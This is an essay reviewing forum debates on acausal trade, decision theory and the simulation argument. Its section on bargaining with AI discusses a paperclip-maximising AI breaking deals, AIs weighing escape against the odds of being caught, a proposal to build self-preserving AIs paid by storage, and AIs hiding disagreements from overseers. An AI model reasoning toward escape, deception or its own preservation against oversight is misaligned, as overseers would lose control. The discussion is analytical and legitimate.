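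A sceptic in the thread was ready to treat things outside our light cone, the region that light signals could connect with us, as real, but objected that we don't know how much is out there, how many agents it contains, or what share of them would trade. mako yass replied, "You don't need certainty to do acausal trade," and called the unknowns "baby problems for baby animals". mako yass argued that a mature civilization could simulate the histories of other civilizations, or survey the technological species it can reach and extrapolate from them. It wouldn't have to simulate anyone's enormous later stages, because values probably stop changing after the singularity, the point at which machine intelligence takes off.

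mako yass is right about certainty. Suppose a trade costs you 1 and is worth 5 to you if the other side does its part. You should make it if your being the sort of agent who trades raises the chance of that by more than 1/5. What matters is the increase, however. If the others would have made triangles anyway, you have paid for nothing, and if universes that reward you are exactly balanced by universes that punish you, the increase is zero.

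Simulated histories could help to estimate that increase. They would help much less with estimating how many civilizations exist, which was also part of the sceptic's complaint, and they would work best for distant regions with physics like ours. Another commenter, in *help me understand how do multiverse acausal trades work*, worried that there are more possible agents than there are atoms in the universe multiplied by the femtoseconds in its history, so giving any particular agent even one atom's attention for one femtosecond would be far too much. Someone replied that you need only find one suitable partner, and could look for agents with modest, easily satisfied wants. The commenter who had raised the worry answered that nobody could find such a partner, and that you would have to average over all the agents anyway. Neither comment was addressed to mako yass, but a survey of evolved species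 does little to answer that objection unless one restricts the trade to universes fairly like our own.

mako yass didn't claim that much depended on it. Asked for a more important application, mako yass mentioned simulationism, admitted to knowing of no really important trades between universes, and left the matter for superintelligences to think about.

### Would a CDT agent learn to trade?

Even if acausal trade is worth having, mako yass was not sure that it rules out building an AI on CDT (which considers only what an act causes), since such an AI would "usually correct its decision theory later on". mako yass also thought that trade between universes lacks the feature that makes some bargains hard to keep.

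The standard example of such a bargain is Parfit's hitchhiker, named after the philosopher Derek Parfit, which Yudkowsky and Soares discuss in a section of their paper. An agent is dying in a desert. A driver who is very good at reading people will take it to town only if she expects it to pay her once they arrive. By then the agent is safe and gains nothing by paying. A CDT agent would therefore keep its money, and the driver can see this, so she leaves it in the desert. An FDT agent would pay, so it gets the lift.

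According to mako yass, when the other party is in a different universe, you can't wait for them to comply and then defect, because you never see them comply and neither action comes before or after the other. They do their part only if they work out that it is your nature to do yours.

That removes the temptation to cheat *after* the other side has done its part. But a CDT agent defects even without seeing the other side's move, and even against its exact copy.

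The claim that the agent would correct itself has a similar problem. If the agent knows that someone will copy it tomorrow and make the two copies play the dilemma, it has an ordinary causal reason to rewrite itself as a cooperator today. Both copies will inherit the change, and each will get 2 instead of 1. But if the copy already exists in another room, the agent can't change it by rewriting itself. If the copy defects, the rewritten agent gets 0 instead of 1, so CDT gives it no reason to change. A partner in another universe is always like the copy in the other room, because neither the agent nor any successor it designs can affect that partner.

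This argument comes from a separate debate about whether to build CDT agents. Neither side was answering mako yass, but the argument is still a serious problem for the 2025 comment. One side concluded that a CDT agent and its descendants would get nothing from the rest of the multiverse except by accident. The other side was content with that, doubting that anyone can affect other parts of the multiverse at all.

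In a discussion of *If we’re in a sim, it’s being used for acausal trade*, a commenter said that you don't have to solve decision theory to be confident in acausal trade, any more than you have to solve ethics to know that murder is wrong. They also thought that even CDT agents could trade through simulations. If an agent may be the simulated version that its partner is examining, its choice may *cause* the partner to cooperate. That would help mako yass's case, but the agent would have to know how likely it is to be the simulation, so its decision would again depend on the probability of being a particular agent.

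### Bargaining with an AI

FDT doesn't make an agent kind. This is the reply to people who hope that an AI with the wrong goals would leave humanity a few stars because its decision theory favours cooperation. An AI that wants only paperclips cooperates only when that gets it more paperclips. Suppose humans let one out because they think there is a 50% chance that it will give them half the universe. If they would have let out a treacherous AI too, it gets twice as many paperclips by breaking the bargain as by keeping it. Only someone who can tell an honest AI from a treacherous one can trade with it, and people who understood its mind that well could probably build one that wanted to help them in the first place.

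mako yass was not the target here either, and the argument leaves trade between superintelligences alone, since they may be able to read one another. But it is a strong objection to any plan that depends on humans reading an AI's intentions. mako yass's proposal for bargaining with AIs depends more on the AI reading ours.

mako yass (2024), in *Do not delete your misaligned AGI*, recommended keeping copies of every potentially dangerous AI in long-term storage, so that people could later reward the ones that had cooperated. An AI that expects deletion has nothing to lose by trying to escape. In a later quick take, mako yass wondered whether the first very capable AIs should be built for "incentivizability" before alignment. It may be easier to build a system that provably pursues its own preservation than one that pursues even a rough version of human preferences, and people can pay the first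 kind by keeping it safe.

The proposal works only for systems whose wants are "concave", meaning that each extra share of the world is worth less to them than the last. A convex system values each extra share more than the last, and mako yass expects it to attempt an escape even with a 99% chance of getting caught. A 3% chance might be enough to deter a sufficiently concave system.

An example with invented numbers shows how concave it would have to be. Suppose a system gets 1% of the world's resources if it behaves, everything if it escapes, and nothing if it tries to escape and gets caught. Let the value of a share *s* be *s* for a linear system, √*s* for a concave one and *s*² for a convex one. The linear system behaves only if its chance of getting caught is above 99%, the concave one if it is above 90%, and the convex one if it is above 99.99%. To be deterred by a 3% chance, a system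 must value its 1% at more than 97% of the value of having everything. A system that wanted little besides survival might value it that highly. mako yass also raised the case of linear systems, and suspected they would be much more willing to take the risk.

The humans in this bargain are in the position of Parfit's hitchhiker. Once the AI is safely in storage, they have already had its cooperation and would gain by withholding the reward. mako yass expects them to give it anyway, because they will want to and because they will know that the AI cooperated based on "a judgement of character". In *All of mako yass's Comments + Replies*, the reward would depend on how much bargaining power the AI had and how much it trusted people who couldn't guarantee that they would keep their word.

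Matthew Barnett, who favours giving AIs legal freedoms, replied to mako yass that this wouldn't reassure them. He compared their position to being made in a laboratory by aliens who would freeze you if you ever disobeyed, with some vague prospect of revival. You would be terrified and have every reason to hide your disagreements. The comparison is most convincing for an AI that, like a person, wants to act on its goals now. An AI that cares only about surviving in the end might not mind the wait, but it would still have to believe the promise of revival.

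## Do we probably live in a simulation?

Simulationism, which mako yass offered as an important application of acausal trade, goes back to an argument that Bostrom published in 2003. He imagined civilizations with enough computing power to run "ancestor simulations", recreations of their own history whose inhabitants are conscious. By his estimate, a computer with the mass of a planet could run the entire mental history of humankind in one second, using less than a millionth of its power. He concluded that at least one of these is true:

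1. Almost all civilizations at our stage die out before they can run such simulations.
2. Almost none of the civilizations that could run them do so.
3. We almost certainly live in one.

The argument depends on how many people are simulated and how many are real. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 1 civilization in 100 gets the technology, 1 in 100 of those uses it, and each user simulates a million histories with as many people as its own. That makes 1/100 × 1/100 × 1,000,000 = 100 simulated histories for every real one. If you are equally likely to be anyone in any of them, the chance that you are simulated is 100/101, or about 99%.

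Bostrom doesn't claim that we are simulated. The philosopher Teruji Thomas points out in *Simulation Expectation* (2024) that Bostrom seems to give only about a 1/3 chance that simulated people are a large majority. mako yass goes further and calls simulationism "an incredibly straightforward implication of the laws of economics and technology".

### Do simulations make the world more complicated?

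That remark comes from a 2025 exchange with a LessWrong user who thought the simulation hypothesis was theology restated in terms of computers. The user said that positing simulators, like positing God, adds a layer to reality, predicts nothing we can check, and doesn't explain where they came from. The user also appealed to Occam's razor, since a world with simulators seems to take more information to describe.

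mako yass replied that the razor, in its Solomonoff form, applies to the laws that generate a world and not to whatever the laws produce. The simplest good theory of gravity implies that there are black holes, so a cosmology without them would need an extra rule to forbid them. To keep simulations out, mako yass argued, you would likewise have to add a rule like "nothing too weird and hidden is allowed to happen".

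This is a good answer to the objection about simplicity. The critic tried to restore the penalty by counting computation as well as program length, as in the "speed prior", which gives less weight to worlds that take longer to compute. mako yass answered that our universe "doesn't care at all about runtime". For much the same reason, mako yass rejects a popular argument for simulationism, that the speed of light, the Planck length and other oddities of physics look like a programmer's shortcuts. Much of physics isn't discrete, and as far as mako yass knows, the work of simulating it grows exponentially with the number of particles. If each extra particle doubled the work, 300 particles would take about 10^90 steps.

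In *Arguments for the singularity are also (weak) arguments for theism*, a LessWrong commenter used the same prior to reach the opposite conclusion. The commenter said you should act as if you aren't in a simulation unless the simplest explanation of your universe puts it inside one. That would be right if the simulators' world needed additional laws. But if the simulators live under the same laws as we do, one program generates both the original history and the simulations of it. You then can't use simplicity to decide which one you are in, and you have to go back to counting.

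The comparison with black holes is less helpful there, because a simulation exists only if somebody decides to run it, while a black hole forms whenever enough matter collapses. The critic also pointed out that astronomers have observed black holes.

### Who has to prove what?

The critic thought that whoever makes the positive claim has to prove it. mako yass called this principle "just wrong" as a rule for beliefs, because it leads people to act confidently as if many things that probably exist did not. We can live our lives while remaining uncertain. Calling simulationism unfalsifiable doesn't help the critic's case either, since its denial is also unfalsifiable.

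mako yass is right that a burden of proof isn't a probability. It tells a court what to do when the evidence runs out, and a person who only wants to know how likely something is has no use for it. But two claims can both be unfalsifiable without being equally likely. The critic in fact ended up with a ranking, putting simulation above traditional theology and below an unsimulated world, so by then the two mostly disagreed about how likely it was.

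The critic also said that extraordinary claims need extraordinary evidence. mako yass replied that heliocentrism, evolution and plate tectonics became convincing through new analysis of mundane evidence that had been available for decades or centuries. That's fair, but each of those theories explained many details that were hard to explain under rival theories. Simulationism explains few such details, and mako yass says that nobody proposed it to explain why anything exists.

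The critic's last argument was that the simulators would have the same reason to think they were simulated, and so would *their* simulators, without end. This isn't much of a problem, because the chain can stop somewhere, and if everyone in it believes they are simulated, only the people at the ground level are wrong. mako yass didn't answer this argument but said it "doesn't really matter" whether we believe the simulation hypothesis today.

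### Would anyone bother?

Another LessWrong user, replying to the blogger Scott Alexander rather than mako yass, doubts that a superintelligence would want to simulate us when it could be creating bliss or preparing to deal with its rivals. The user says that even with enormous resources, they themselves would never collect thousands of stones and sort them into prime-numbered piles. A human civilization that had tamed AI might also object morally to simulating people.

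mako yass thinks that species descended from living things would do it mainly out of curiosity. When someone suggested that a civilization might want to know how possible adversaries develop, mako yass thought that was a good reason too. *Our Reality*, a LessWrong essay from April 2025, makes it the main one: an AI expanding through space simulates many histories like ours to find out what kinds of superintelligence it may meet.

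None of these purposes requires an exact copy of the past. makoyass wrote on the Effective Altruism Forum that simulators would usually want to gather "statistics about the possible outcomes" or watch histories like their own. A population of fictional people who fit the period might give about the same spread of outcomes as the real one. So it may not matter that nobody could recover enough detail to recreate you or me.

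But a simulator who wants statistics also has a reason to stop. Estimating how often a 50–50 outcome occurs takes 2,500 runs for a standard error of one percentage point and 250,000 for a tenth of a point. Bostrom's planet-sized computer could run far more simulations than that.

The sceptic also objects that the simulation argument works only if simulators run mostly ancestor simulations. Many simulated worlds would have no history or a visible god, whereas ours has a coherent past going back to the Big Bang. Suppose there are 100 ancestor simulations and a million fantasy worlds for every real history. You can rule out the fantasy worlds by looking around, and the odds that you are simulated are still 100 to 1. The objection works only if you treat yourself as a random draw from all observers. You would then have about one chance in 10,000 of seeing a world like this if all those fantasy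 worlds existed, but you would be certain to see one if there were no simulations.

### A small chance of very many simulations

Thomas, who wasn't responding to mako yass either, has an argument that works even if simulations are unlikely. It starts from a problem with Bostrom's reasoning that affects mako yass's version at least as much. If we live in a simulation, the economics and technology we know are those of a simulated world, and the world outside may be quite different. The worry is common enough to have an entry in *The Simulation Argument FAQ*.

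Thomas therefore starts by supposing that you are *not* simulated, so that what you know about the world is true of the real world. On that supposition, you estimate how many simulated people like you there are for each real one. Thomas proves, under some assumptions discussed below, that the odds that you are simulated are at least as high as this expected ratio.

In Thomas's example, if you are real, there is a 90% chance that nobody simulates people like you and a 10% chance that simulated people outnumber real ones by 100 to 1. The expected ratio of simulated to real people is 0.9 × 0 + 0.1 × 100 = 10. Being real has a weight of 9 in a world without simulations and 1 in a world with them. Being simulated has a weight of 100, because in a world with simulations you are 100 times as likely to be simulated as real. The odds that you are simulated are therefore 100 to 10, or 10 to 1.

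This makes the comparison with piles of stones much less comforting. Even a 1% chance that somebody runs 2,500 histories like ours gives an expected ratio of 25. Anyone who resists the argument this way has to think that simulations are extremely unlikely, or that their makers would run very few.

One assumption is that you have no other important evidence about whether you are simulated. But we seem to know that the universe is vast and mostly lifeless. If we do know this, it is evidence that we are real, because simulators would probably save effort by making a small inhabited region and faking the rest. Thomas tentatively answers that we may know only that the universe *looks* vast and lifeless, as it would in a good simulation.

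The other assumption is that you are equally likely to be any of the people in question. mako yass has argued for years that observers may differ in measure, and so can't simply accept this assumption. In the 2025 exchange, mako yass called the possible difference in measure one of the only objections still worth taking seriously. A simulation of our universe would have to be very rough, and one built to answer large questions might leave out the details of anyone's thoughts. The people in it might then have much less measure than real people. If each had a thousandth as much, an expected ratio of 25 would give odds of 0.025 to 1, or about a 2% chance of being simulated.

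### The Teeming Consortium

Six years earlier, in the April Fools' Day essay *I found a wild explanation for two big anomalies in metaphysics*, mako yass had imagined simulators who did the opposite and gave their minds extra measure. The essay must be from 2019, because mako yass quotes a joke about April Fools' Day that "a great writer" made "last year", and the joke appears in an April episode of the Astral Codex Ten Podcast (2018).

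The essay is about two puzzles. One is the panpsychist's puzzle of why we are alive when most matter is dead. The other is why we live so early in history. Roughly 100 billion people have lived so far, and if 100 trillion eventually do, only one in a thousand will have lived as early as us. According to the doomsday argument, our earliness is evidence that those later people will never exist.

mako yass's solution is that life eventually takes over almost everything. It arises in most universes, and there are few barriers that an intelligent species can't cross. When such species meet, they need a goal they can all accept, and they settle on making as much life as possible. Planets are an inefficient way to do this, since most of a planet is stone. So the species turn matter into computers that simulate living things, with only rough approximations of the stones and most of the mass and energy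 devoted to bodies and minds.

Most matter would then be part of something alive, and a panpsychist should expect to be alive. We also wouldn't really be early, because our young civilization would be a small part of a very old one. On mako yass's account, the consortium simulates such beginnings because it thinks life has to fight its way up out of the dirt.

The theory gives simulators the motive that the sceptic couldn't find, but mako yass admitted knowing few humans who have advocated such a goal. The theory also works only if measure increases with mass or energy.

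mako yass's own objection was about entropy, meaning roughly matter whose usable energy is gone. Stars burn for billions of years before anyone can use them. However well the consortium manages what remains, its computers will eventually stop, and the same matter will lie dead for much longer than it was alive. If the simulations run for a trillion years and the dead matter lasts another thousand trillion, only about a thousandth of the total is life, and it is again strange that we are alive.

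One way to avoid the problem is to say that entropy has no measure, but mako yass thought this was nearly as arbitrary as saying that dead things have none. Another is to contain the entropy permanently, using computers that consume no energy and undiscovered reserves of energy. mako yass wondered whether a pattern in Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off by fixed rules, could seal off a region of random cells. A commenter replied that this was a poor model because different grids can lead to the same next grid, while the laws of physics are reversible. Someone then suggested a reversible grid, which would be a better test but doesn't settle whether the entropy could be contained.

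avturchin's suggestion of counting only observers who can think about anthropics would get rid of the entropy problem, but also of the first puzzle, and with it much of the reason for the theory. Only our earliness would be left to explain. avturchin saw two possibilities: either all civilizations decline and ours will too, or we are in a simulation whose makers want past minds to have high measure, perhaps to outweigh those controlled by a hostile AI.

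### Promising an afterlife

In the same essay, mako yass raised the idea of promising an afterlife to the people in our future simulations, to make it more likely that our own simulators have promised us one. We can't affect what our simulators have already decided, but if they reason as we do, our making the promise is correlated with their having made it, just as an FDT agent's cooperation is correlated with its copy's.

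mako yass had written a post about theories of this kind before, and now disowned it as "way dry to the point of hostility". Some of its arguments failed once mako yass took relative measure into account: we probably couldn't "afford" the promise, and it wouldn't be a good use of resources for most kinds of agents. mako yass didn't name the post or show the calculation, but held out some hope for a different version.

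To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose there are 1,000 simulated people for every real one, only real people ever have to provide afterlives, and an afterlife takes 1 unit of resources to provide and is worth 1 unit to receive. If real and simulated people have equal measure, you have a 1/1,001 chance of being real and having to use 1,000 units, and a 1,000/1,001 chance of being simulated and receiving 1. The expected loss and expected gain are both about 0.999, so you gain nothing overall by making the promise. If each simulated person has a tenth of a real person's measure, your chance of being real rises to 1/101, the expected loss is about 9.9, and the expected gain is only 0.99. The promise is then worth making only if you value an afterlife at more than ten times the resources it takes to provide.

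Even that assumes that our simulators decide as we do. Greene (2018), in *The Termination Risks of Simulation Science*, makes the related argument that expecting our civilization to run many simulations of its past should affect whether we think we are in one. Thomas denies that running simulations must make it more likely that we are in one. In one of Thomas's examples, a real world runs 100 simulations, each of which runs 100 more. Of the 10,101 worlds, 10,100 are simulated, but 10,000 of those run no simulations. Of the 101 worlds that do, one is real. So finding that your world runs simulations lowers the odds that it is simulated, from 10,100 to 1 down to 100 to 1.

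This may not defeat the promise, which is meant to improve what happens to us if we *are* simulated, however likely that is. The sceptic's doubt about the simulators' character is a bigger problem. If they cared about our well-being, the sceptic says, we probably wouldn't be here. mako yass's consortium might reply that it can't have life without a "bloody, painful, brutally random" history. But that is a reason to simulate our suffering, and it gives us little reason to expect anything afterwards.
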